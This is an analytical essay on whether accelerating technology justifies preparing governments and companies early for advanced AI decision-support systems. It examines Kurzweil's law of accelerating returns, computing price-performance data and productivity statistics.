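# Does Accelerating Technology Justify Preparing Institutions Early for Advanced Decision-Support Systems?

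## The argument and its terms

Governments, companies and international bodies have used computers to help make decisions since the 1960s. Several writers now argue that these institutions should start changing before the next generation of such systems arrives. They say that technology is advancing at an accelerating rate and will soon supply much better advice than any minister or manager can get today. In their view, an institution that waits until the better systems are on sale will need years to learn how to buy, test and use them, and may most need good advice during those years. Critics reply that progress is steady or slowing, that institutions absorb new tools slowly whatever happens, or that nobody can prepare for machines whose form is still unknown.

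The American inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the claim that technology is accelerating. His *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) described technology as a feedback loop, in which better technology speeds the making of still better technology, and concluded that change is at least exponential. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse considered what this means for institutions in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They think AI able to do the work of human researchers would more likely than not produce a century of technological progress within a decade, and that some preparations have to be made beforehand. Lizka Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), also for Forethought, argued for preparing the US federal government in particular, because it is falling behind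 private companies in its use of AI.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumptions behind forecasts that self-improving machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor allow that AI methods may improve very fast. But they compare AI with electricity and expect its large effects to take decades, because organisations have to rebuild their work around it.

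### Decision-support systems

A decision-support system is a computer system that helps people decide by supplying information, forecasts, analysis or recommendations, but leaves the decision to them. A program that refuses a loan without human review is therefore decision automation, a neighbouring field that Power, Heavin and Keenan's *Decision Systems Redux* reviews together with decision support. Human judgment has long been part of the definition. According to Averweg's *Historical Overview of Decision Support Systems (DSS)*, Peter Keen and Michael Scott Morton's 1978 textbook confined the term to decisions where computers can be of value "but where the manager's judgment is essential".

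The companies of the mid-1960s had management information systems, which produced periodic reports, mostly from the accounts. A manager could read such a report but could not try anything out on it. In 1966 Scott Morton, then a doctoral student at Harvard, sat marketing and production managers in front of a 21-inch screen with a light pen, linked by modem to a pair of large computers, and had them plan the production of laundry equipment. The name came in 1971, according to Power, in *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, when Anthony Gorry and Scott Morton proposed "decision support systems" for the decisions that no fixed procedure settles. (Averweg credits Keen with the term, in the late 1970s. The 1971 article is earlier, so Power's account looks like the right one.)

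The field then branched into several kinds of system. VisiCalc, the spreadsheet that Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston invented in 1978, let managers build their own models cheaply. The same year, Lockheed-Georgia began building an executive information system, a set of fixed screens of company data that analysts kept up to date for senior staff. Data warehouses followed, and Wal-Mart's grew from about 5 terabytes in 1995 to more than 24 in 1997. Researchers at Stanford wrote MYCIN, a rule-based program that helped physicians diagnose blood diseases from symptoms. The University of Arizona built a meeting room for groups, with a U-shaped table and 16 workstations, and in 1985 Gregory Kersten published NEGO, a tool to support negotiations. From about 1995 the web made all of these available through a browser. Power cites a 1988 review of fifteen years of research on model-based systems that found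 the evidence encouraging but uneven.

Present AI advisers cover a broader range of subjects than earlier systems such as MYCIN, which covered only blood diseases. Elicit is a company whose software searches and summarises scientific literature. In *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, a talk from October 2025, its chief executive described an unfinished version that takes questions such as what would happen if California tried to secede. The user first chooses which sources and outcomes matter, and the software then returns a table giving each outcome's probability, political consequences and likely timeline. Clicking any entry shows the quotation behind it. From here on, "advanced decision-support system" means a system whose advice matches or beats that of human experts across many subjects.

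*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sorts the promising tools into two kinds. Epistemic tools help people know what is true or what is likely to happen. They include fact-checkers, forecasting systems and, more speculatively, aids to ethical reasoning. Coordination tools help groups agree. A negotiation tool might search a vast number of possible deals for one that suits everybody, and a verification system might monitor whether the parties keep to it. "Structured transparency" tools might let rivals check each other for one specific danger, such as a weapons programme, without exposing everything else.

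The split matters for institutional preparation, meaning the changes an institution makes before it needs a technology, such as new rules, staff skills, data, purchasing procedures and tests. A ministry can adopt a forecasting tool by itself, but a verification system is useless to it until the other side also accepts the readings.

### What "accelerating" means

Acceleration is a rise over time in the rate of progress on a stated measure. Most of the confusion comes from the word "rate", which can mean the amount gained each year or the percentage gained each year. Suppose a measure of computer performance rises from 100 to 200 in a year. Linear growth would add the same amount, 100, every year. Exponential growth would add the same percentage, 100%, every year, so the yearly amount would rise. In super-exponential growth, the yearly percentage also rises (in the table it goes from 100%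 to 150%, then 200%, and so on). An S-curve looks exponential at first and then slows towards a limit, here 1,000.

| Growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Gain in year 5 | Gain in year 5, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 100 | 20% |
| Exponential | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 100% |
| Super-exponential | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,500 | 5,250 | 21,000 | 15,750 | 300% |
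| S-curve | 100 | 200 | 360 | 559 | 740 | 865 | 125 | 17% |

In the exponential row, the yearly gain rises from 100 to 1,600 while the percentage gain stays at 100, so growth is accelerating when measured in amounts and steady when measured in percentages. Thorstad makes the same distinction between absolute and relative growth, notes that "growth rate" normally means relative growth, and concludes that exponential growth accelerates only in the weaker, absolute sense.

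An example from Kurzweil shows how easily people confuse the two senses. The general public did not notice when the Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s, but did notice when it grew from 20 million to 80 million over two years a decade later. The percentage growth was the same in both periods, but the second added a thousand times as many nodes. Many disputes over whether technology is accelerating arise because one person is measuring growth in percentages and the other in amounts. Kurzweil also makes the stronger claim that the percentage itself is rising, which he calls "double" exponential growth. Evidence of plain exponential growth does not establish that claim.

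The scale also matters. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies by the same factor. If a system's advice improved by one grade each time its computing power doubled, exponential growth in computing power would produce only linear growth in the quality of advice, which is what a ministry cares about.

Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% annual growth, and twenty years with a doubling every two years. Most people who forecast an explosion of machine intelligence therefore assume faster growth. They usually assume hyperbolic growth, which is super-exponential and reaches infinity at a finite date. In a model that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, multiplies by a thousand within 17.9 months and becomes infinite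 at 18 months.

Anyone making such a forecast risks mistaking an S-curve for lasting acceleration. The S-curve in the table gains 100, then 160, then 199 before its gains shrink, so an observer who looks at absolute gains in year 3 sees acceleration. The percentage gains fall from the second year on, which gives an earlier hint of the slowdown if the data are clean enough to show it. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model published in 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026, a year that is now almost over. The 2019 United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

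### Lead time and warning time

Lead time is the time an institution needs from deciding to prepare until it can use a system well. Warning time is the time between a clear sign that a technology is coming and its arrival. If lead time is longer than warning time, an institution that waits for the clear sign will be late by the difference between them. With a lead time of six years and a warning time of two, it will be four years late. If warning time is longer, the institution can wait and still be ready, and the case for starting early mostly disappears.

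Vaintrob finds several causes of long lead times in the US government. Technical staff are scarce, purchasing is convoluted, computers are old, and much of the data is scattered or still on paper. New specialists need vetting before they can start, and officials risk a good deal by trying something new but gain little if it works. Lead times can shorten, however. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) found that federal adoption had sped up in recent years, though bottlenecks remained and a handful of large agencies accounted for much of the use. A crisis can also shorten lead times when an agency skips tests and security checks. Vaintrob counts such rushing among the main dangers of a late start, and the word "well" in the definition excludes it.

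Warning time is harder to estimate. After one year all four rows of the table stand at 200, so nobody could tell them apart. Econlib (2005), an economics website, asked readers of an essay on Kurzweil how anyone will know, if growth is so nonlinear, that the world is on the steep path until it is nearly at the top. In a talk to an audience that expected powerful AI soon, Elicit's chief executive guessed that perhaps 6 to 12 months would separate human-level AI from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond that level. But superintelligence is a much higher bar than good advice. The same talk suggests that developers can build many decision-support tools with the AI they already have, so the warning time for those tools is roughly zero.

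How far a late institution falls behind depends on the shape of the curve. Vaintrob points out that if progress is faster than linear, a fixed lag in time becomes a growing gap in capability. In the table, an institution one year behind the linear row is always 100 units behind, while one that is a year behind the exponential row is 100 units behind in year 1 and 1,600 behind in year 5. But the second institution has half of what the leaders have in both years, so the ambiguity about amounts and percentages applies here too. A regulator that needs to keep up with the firms it supervises may be no worse off in year 5 than it was at the start. For an institution one year behind the S-curve, the gap widens to 199 units and then closes by itself.

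### The five premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. *Progress is accelerating.* The tests come in the next three sections: Kurzweil's own data, then growth in the economy and in science, then measures of AI progress.
2. *It will soon yield advanced decision-support systems.* The record of past forecasts is the test of "soon", and the measured benefits of decision support are the test of how good the advice is.
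3. *Institutions have long lead times.* The test is how long adoption, the spread of a technology into regular use as distinct from its invention, has taken so far.
4. *Being late costs more than being early.* The test is the comparison of preparing now with waiting.
5. *Preparations made now will fit the systems that arrive.* Earlier attempts to prepare ahead of a technology are the test, and the result shapes the choice of preparations.

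The first premise, that technology is accelerating, is less essential than the others. If present systems are already close to expert level, steady progress will reach it soon enough. In a March 2025 Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that the best models outscored PhD-level experts on a set of hard science questions, but warned that such tests leave out long projects and unwritten know-how. Acceleration shortens the warning time. The argument does need the other four premises. Someone who gives each of those four an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, gives all four together about 41%, which may still be enough to act on if preparing takes few resources and being late would be ruinous.

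Premise 2 can also fail for reasons unrelated to speed. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They suspect that the best teams, using simple software, already get nearly all that anyone could from the available information. If so, faster computers will not make one of the kinds of advice governments most want much better than what the best teams already provide.

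On premise 3, the two camps agree more than their conclusions suggest. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products from them, deciding to use a product, and the product's spread through society. They argue that the last steps would stay slow even if the first became arbitrarily fast, and infer that people will have time to adapt. Vaintrob starts from the same slowness in government but infers that government should hurry, because companies are moving faster. The crux is whether anyone else gets dangerously far ahead while the institution is still learning. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the bad case with a thought experiment in which the past century's technology arrives on schedule but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

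Under Premise 4, both delay and haste carry risks. 80,000 Hours warns that an institution that leaves the tools to the market may get them only after the dangerous systems have arrived. Vaintrob wants faster adoption but warns that a hasty start could give outsiders influence over government systems or put unreliable software in charge of important tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against premise 5 by analogy. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they say, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, takes them to mean that anything people do today about superintelligence will prove misdirected. The reviewer adds that this does not apply to laws about present AI or the somewhat stronger versions due soon. Advanced decision-support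 systems could belong with either superintelligence or this nearer-term AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to react quickly to effects that nobody foresaw. Their objection therefore applies most to detailed rules for hypothetical systems, and much less to skilled staff and usable data, which an institution would want for almost any system.

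## Checking Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's 2001 essay contains the boldest version of premise 1, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. Unlike most writers on the subject, he prints his equations and describes his data, so a reader can check his argument step by step.

### What the law says

Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage supplies the tools for making the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now they design chips using computers that work out many of the details. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, which he argues increases the growth rate.

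Kurzweil accepts that each method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually runs out, but he argues that a new one takes over as the old one nears its limit, so overall growth continues. By his count, computing has gone through five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

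Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of the instructions per second that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, on 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, the points curve upwards instead of lying on a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

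### The equations

The essay's later part has a small model of why this should happen. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that each moment's addition to W is proportional to V. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself:

dW/dt = c·W, so W = W₀·e^(ct)

This is exponential growth at a steady percentage. To make the percentage rise, he adds spending on computing, which grows exponentially at rate n, and makes the addition to knowledge proportional to spending times V:

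dW/dt = c·e^(nt)·W, so W = W₀·exp[(c/n)(e^(nt) − 1)]

The percentage growth is now c·e^(nt), which itself rises exponentially, so this is a true double exponential. (Kurzweil's own algebra slips here. In the formula he prints, the exponent contains t twice, and the two multiply to give t². A growth rate of that kind rises by the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. His assumptions lead to a faster curve than the one he wrote down.)

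The result depends on the assumption that doubling knowledge doubles the speed of discovery, however much people already know. If improvements get even somewhat harder to find as they accumulate, doubling knowledge less than doubles the speed, so that dW/dt = c·e^(nt)·W^φ with φ below 1. The growth rate of W then eventually settles at n/(1 − φ), and the double exponential, the most distinctive part of the law, becomes a plain exponential. With φ at 0.5 and spending rising 10% a year, for example, knowledge ends up growing at about 20% a year.

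For the twentieth-century data Kurzweil uses a separate formula, with constants that he chose to match the machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It implies a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2025. The 2025 figure was a prediction when he published it and can now be compared with what happened.

### A century of progress in 25 years

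Kurzweil then estimates that the rate of progress in technology as a whole, not just in computers, doubles about every ten years. He concludes that 100 years of progress at the 2001 rate will take 25 years, and that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at that rate.

If the rate today is 1, the rate after t years is 2^(t/10). Progress over T years is the area under that curve:

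progress = (10/ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1)

For 25 years, this gives 14.43 × 4.66, or about 67 years' worth of progress. A century's worth takes about 30 years, and a full century brings about 14,800 years' worth. Kurzweil's figures seem to come from a shortcut that counts every year in a decade at the rate reached at the decade's end. The first decade then counts as 20 years, the second as 40, and the next five years as another 40, for a total of 100.

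| Span | Kurzweil's figure | Formula | Each decade at its closing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 25 years | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Twenty-first century | 20,000 | 14,800 | 20,460 |
| Twentieth century | 25, later 20 | 14 | 20 |

The later figure for the twentieth century comes from Kurzweil's *celebrating* (2020), a set of essays reissued for the fifteenth anniversary of his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

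Kurzweil also says that the acceleration is itself growing, so the doubling time should shrink. That could account for either a century's worth of progress in 25 years or 20,000 years' worth in a century, but not both. For a century's worth in 25 years, the doubling time has to fall from ten years to about five within those 25 years. If it keeps halving every 25 years, the whole century brings more than 10^16 years' worth of progress, far more than 20,000. For 20,000 years' worth in a century, the doubling time need only fall from ten years to about nine by 2100, but then the first 25 years bring only about 68 years' worth.

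The unit itself is a bigger problem than an overstatement of a third to a half, because nobody can measure "years of progress". One way to test the unit is to run the formula backwards. With a ten-year doubling time, all the progress made between 1900 and 1950 equals about five months of progress at the rate of 2000. Those five months would have to include the invention of the aeroplane, nuclear energy and the transistor. A longer doubling time early in the century would make the figure larger, and Kurzweil does think doubling was slower then, but he gives no measurements of overall progress that would show how much slower.

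Kurzweil's 2005 book has its own version of the sum. It counts the twentieth century as 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate, then allows 14 years for the next 20 years' worth of progress and seven for the 20 after that. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess takes this to an absurd conclusion. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would be infinite in 2028. This reading is too harsh. Under steady ten-year doubling, successive blocks of 20 years' progress take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, so the first two are close to Kurzweil's but the halving does not continue. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, also rejected the infinity. He compared the Singularity, his name for a period of change too fast for people to follow, to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are very large but finite.

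### Choosing what to measure

The computing data are firmer, but they depend on what one counts. Kurzweil bases his yearly doubling partly on Moore's law. He argues that every two years a chip gets twice as many transistors and they run twice as fast, so its computing power quadruples. Ilkka Tuomi disputed both the transistor claim and the speed claim in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002).

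Tuomi plotted every Intel processor up to the Pentium III and found that the transistor count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then every 33 months, then every 54 months across the early Pentium families. The count then jumped, largely because Intel began putting memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor. This change took one Celeron model from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a couple of months. Desktop clock speeds also fell short of doubling every two years, rising about fourfold in the decade from 1976 instead of 32-fold.

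Dates are as ambiguous as counts. The 16-kilobit memory chip, which several companies made, could be dated to 1976 based on availability, or perhaps to 1983 based on the number shipped. Someone who can choose between dates this far apart can make almost any trend look like a straight line on a graph.

Tuomi's case is weaker than it sounds when growth is averaged over the long run. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. The count therefore doubled every 24.5 months on average, very close to the two years that Intel co-founder Gordon Moore proposed in 1975. The growth was irregular, and the popular figure of 18 months was wrong, but the trend was exponential.

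Kurzweil says that transistor counts are the wrong measure. He prefers speed per unit of cost, which also captures improvements such as better circuit design and working on several instructions at once. Tuomi's price data are a direct test of this measure. Economists had mostly found that quality-adjusted computer prices fell by 20% to 30% a year up to the late 1980s. Tuomi converts this into a halving every 45 or 32 months, but those are the times a price takes to double when it rises by 20% or 30% a year. A price that falls at those rates halves in 37 or 23 months.

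Tuomi also quotes a later series for desktop computers, in which prices fell 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. The time it took prices to halve therefore shrank from 42 months to 20 and then to 16. This is some of the better evidence for acceleration in the 1990s, although it comes from a paper written to refute Moore's law. The paper also includes a rival estimate, made with a different method, of only 17% a year for 1995 to 2000, which would make the late 1990s about as slow as the 1980s rather than the fastest years on record.

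### Choosing the points

"Famous" machines are a sample that somebody picked, mostly because they were good in their day. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier accused Kurzweil of choosing points to fit his curves. In *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replied that the trends only get clearer as he adds points, and asked whether Lanier really imagined a calculator of 1901 with better price-performance than the devices of 2001. Nobody does, but that only shows that price-performance has risen. Whether the trend bends upwards on a logarithmic scale depends on exactly which machines are at each end.

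The selection problem is far worse for Kurzweil's other famous chart, in the 2005 book, which shows the time between major milestones shrinking from the first life to the computer. The physicist Theodore Modis collected much of the underlying data, 302 milestones from 15 timelines, and he lists its faults in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). One timeline consisted of his own guesses, another came without dates and he supplied them, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Modis also wonders whether the acceleration could come entirely from memory. People remember more recent events than distant ones, and this alone would crowd the milestones towards the present.

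If so, the crowding should continue up to the year of publication. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) points out that Kurzweil's chart stops about 30 years before the book came out, and calls this a cheat. Kurzweil may have stopped there because it takes time to see which inventions mattered. But if that is the reason, the chart can't show whether change has sped up lately, which is what an institution needs to know.

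### Fit, and then prediction

A curve can fit the data closely and still be the wrong curve. Modis objects that Kurzweil judged his fits by correlation, which can be perfect between two straight lines even when one is nearly vertical and the other nearly flat. A better test is to fit rival curves as well and compare the errors. When Modis did this for American output, an S-curve fit better than the exponential by a factor of about three.

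Logarithmic charts also make large errors look small. Tuomi fitted a single exponential to Intel's transistor counts and found that it was off by about 70% for the 1997 Pentium II, an error that looks minor on a chart spanning four orders of magnitude.

The most demanding check is to compare Kurzweil's curve, unchanged, with later data. His formula implies that $1,000 should buy about 11 million times as much computing in 2025 as in 2001. The best-documented data on actual progress cover graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that now run most AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the GPUs used in machine learning. More recently, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimated that AI chips improved on this measure by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years.

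| Period | Measure | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | Speed per dollar, well-known machines | 3 years | Kurzweil |
| 1950–1966 | Speed per dollar, well-known machines | 2 years | Kurzweil |
| Around 2001 | Speed per dollar, well-known machines | 1 year | Kurzweil |
| 1976–1989 | Desktop computers, quality-adjusted price | 3.5 years | Tuomi |
| 1994–1999 | Desktop computers, quality-adjusted price | 1.3 years | Tuomi |
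| 2006–2021 | GPUs, speed per dollar | 2.5 years | Epoch AI |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips, performance per dollar | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | Prediction of the 2001 formula | 0.9 years | Kurzweil |

Even if computing per dollar had doubled every 1.7 years for all 24 years, it would have risen about 18,000-fold, which is about 1/600 of the predicted increase.

A defender of Kurzweil's law could argue that the measure understates progress. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that the usual figures assume 32-bit arithmetic, while AI training typically uses less precise and faster calculations, and that better software brings large additional gains. Counting these would narrow the gap. But software also improved during the twentieth century, and Kurzweil's chart leaves those gains out, so counting software only after 2001 would make growth appear to speed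 up because the measure had changed.

Kurzweil soon became more cautious. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his 2005 book expected $1,000 to buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, whereas his 2001 formula gives a date of about 2026. Later data on his best-measured trend support exponential growth but contradict his claim that the doubling time is shrinking. The section on past forecasts covers his other dated predictions.

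### Modis and the S-curve

Modis would not grant even the plain exponential for long. He holds that everything which grows naturally, from rabbits in a fenced field to the sales of a new product, follows the logistic curve,

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Modis calculates that this S-curve and the exponential it starts out as differ by 15%, enough for most people to tell them apart, once growth has reached 13% of its ceiling. A process at that point has about a sevenfold increase left. He then looks at past cases for the moment when a seemingly exponential trend began to have serious effects on society, and places it between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. For American oil production he picks the early 1930s, at 7%. If computing is at such a moment now, it has a factor of 7 to 14 to go, and not the factors of billions that Kurzweil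 needs.

Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the milestones. The exponential predicted a new milestone on the scale of the Internet in 2009, another in 2015, and one every six days by 2022. The logistic predicted the next in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. Milestones have not arrived at anything like the exponential rate, so that forecast has failed. This only weakly supports the logistic, though, because Modis admits that the dates could be off by more than 20 years.

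Kurzweil agrees that each method follows an S-curve but replies that methods form a cascade, with each new one picking up where the last leaves off, as has happened at least four times in computing. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, answers that growth slows between the S-curves in such cascades. In the 2012 chapter he adds that the small S-curves sit inside a large one, which also levels off, and he expects a lull of about 20 years in microchips, until around 2030. Kurzweil counters the prediction of a lull by observing that the successor is usually in use before the old method is finished. By about 1960, when engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

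Data since 2012 support Kurzweil on this point. At the slower GPU rate, a doubling every 2.46 years, computing per dollar would have grown by Modis's factor of 14 by about 2021, yet it was still growing by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, during the expected lull. Modis's forecast for the Internet was less accurate still. He expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% for some time, but about two-thirds of the world was online by 2024.

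Modis is surely right that growth in computing must end somewhere, and Kurzweil agrees but puts the physical limits beyond this century. However, Modis could not find the ceiling from the early part of the curve. In his long-run fit to world population, the ceiling was uncertain by as much as 75% either way. Planners therefore have as much reason to distrust anyone who names the year a trend will flatten as anyone who says it never will.

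### From computing to progress in general

Even if computing per dollar keeps doubling every two years or so, that would not by itself show that technology as a whole is accelerating. Kurzweil treats computing as one example of a law that covers all technology, and offers further charts of DNA sequencing, memory, communications and the shrinking size of devices. Most of these are information technologies, and several improve because chips improve, so the charts are not independent evidence for the law.

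*Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Kurzweil picked technologies that obey his law and left out the many that do not. A comment under the review more fairly describes many separate curves with different rates. DNA sequencing sped up several-fold, while the rapid rise in the top speed of flying machines ended once they reached space. *The Perils of Extrapolation* (Frase, 2011) quotes the novelist Charles Stross on a similar mistake made around 1950, when people saw that transport really was getting faster, wrongly expected this to continue, and hardly considered computing, where the big gains were about to come.

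People also disagree about why computing has kept to its trend. Mollick (2006) describes the view that Moore's law is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which chip companies turn the predicted doubling into production targets and then seem to confirm the law by meeting them. Kurzweil considers this explanation but thinks there is a deeper cause, since the growth began decades before there were chips or an industry to set targets. That is a fair point about the long trend, but targets may still have kept the doubling regular in the chip era, and other fields have no such targets.

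Even in computing, results do not always improve in proportion to speed. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plots the strength of chess programs from the 1980s onwards on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The ratings climb in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while the underlying computing power grows exponentially. This is a real example of the "one grade per doubling" case from the previous section. The line is straight partly because the Elo scale is roughly logarithmic, with a fixed number of points representing a fixed ratio of odds. But the steady climb is still the relevant measure for a minister who asks how often the computer's advice will beat the present adviser's, because Elo ratings also compare how often one side beats another.

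Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, states the law chiefly for information technologies, which get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. This narrower version holds up well for computing, where exponential growth has lasted for more than a century, through several changes of method, and continued past 2019, when Kurzweil expected the shrinking of flat circuits to end. But the evidence that the growth rate itself keeps rising stops at about 2000.

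At the GPU and AI-chip rates, an institution with a six-year lead time can expect its money to buy between 5 and 12 times as much computing by the time it is ready. Under the 2001 formula, the figure would be about 140 times, a difference large enough to matter for its budget.

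## Testing acceleration against steady growth in the economy and in science

Computing power per dollar has grown exponentially for a century, but the wider economy has not followed it. Economists usually track technology through total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much a country produces with a given amount of labour and capital. They can't observe TFP directly, so they take the growth of output, subtract the parts due to extra workers and machines, and call the remainder TFP growth, as the forum post *Is growth linear not exponential* explains. If Kurzweil's law covered all technology, TFP's percentage growth rate should have been rising.

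### American productivity since 1890

Productivity growth in the United States rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970. Nordhaus (2017) shows this pattern in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which plots the economist Robert Gordon's productivity series by decade beside Nordhaus's own estimate. Growth averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the supply of fundamental inventions has declined and that this may slow the leading economies.

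In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon interprets the same history differently. He proposes that TFP grows by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth falls. If TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it gains about 0.025 a year. Growth is then about 2.5% in 1947, 1.25% forty years later, when TFP has doubled, and 1% after sixty years. On this view, inventions have not run short, and the slowdown puzzled economists because they expected exponential growth.

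*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) fitted an exponential model and an additive, or straight-line, model to American data for 1947 to 1983 and projected both to 2019. The additive model's projection stayed close to the actual data, while the exponential model's was too high. A longer test, starting in 1890, repeatedly used each model to forecast TFP ten years ahead. It began with a 10% probability that the additive model was the better one. That probability stayed near 10% until the 1970s and then climbed to almost 100%. The additive model's typical forecast error was 0.26, against 0.40 for the exponential model, on a scale where TFP in 1890 is 1.

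The additive model also won in most of the 23 countries they examined, and TFP rose in nearly a straight line in Taiwan and South Korea even during their "miracle" years. China's data favoured neither model. (In the abstract of another version, Jones and colleagues put it more narrowly. They call American growth "conditionally additive" and the foreign data merely consistent with that.)

However, the yearly amount has sometimes jumped. In the American data, it rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950, again with 1890 set to 1, and Philippon finds earlier jumps in the late 1600s and early 1800s. Neither model could have forecast the 1930s jump. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy can fairly reply that AI will bring the next jump. But the evidence does count against a smooth, decades-long acceleration that planners could extrapolate.

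A change in growth would show up slowly in national statistics. Jones and colleagues calculate that with 2% growth and 1% random noise, an observer needs about ten years to tell linear growth from exponential growth. An institution that needs six years to prepare could therefore finish before anyone could tell the two apart from productivity data.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The newest American figures are for labour productivity, or output per hour worked, which can grow faster than TFP because it also rises when workers get more equipment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, labour productivity grew 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The Bureau's first estimate for the year to the end of 2025 was 2.8%, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

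The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that labour productivity has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Growth has therefore accelerated even in percentage terms. At the earlier rate, output per hour would double in about 47 years, and at the current rate it would double in about 32.

AI is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two periods, since the later one starts three years before ChatGPT came out and the earlier one includes the financial crisis. The quarterly figures are also too noisy to show much about the past year. The Bureau has already revised growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change as large as the difference between the two periods.

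### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus asks what an economy would look like on its way to a singularity, which he defines as growth above 20% a year. He notes that cheap computing need not speed up the economy, because people need food and other goods besides information, and production also takes labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch from one input to another when their relative price changes. If it is above 1, ever-cheaper information gradually replaces the scarce inputs and growth speeds up. Below 1, the scarce inputs account for a growing share of costs, and improvements in computing eventually stop mattering for growth.

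The main simulation in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model* assumes a fixed supply of labour, technology that makes capital 10% more productive each year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. By year 80 wages are rising 200% a year, while nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

An economy on that path should leave traces long before growth explodes, and Nordhaus looked for them in American data up to about 2015.

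| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Time left on current trend |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth rising | Negative | – |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive | About 100 years |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | – |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Positive | Over 100 years |
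| Fast growth outside computing that statistics on computing miss | Negative | – |

The last test answers a common objection, made by Google's chief economist Hal Varian, that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus agrees that they miss some of it. But if businesses were buying information technology far better than the statistics show, the industries that use it would have unexplained surges in productivity, and he found none in most of those industries.

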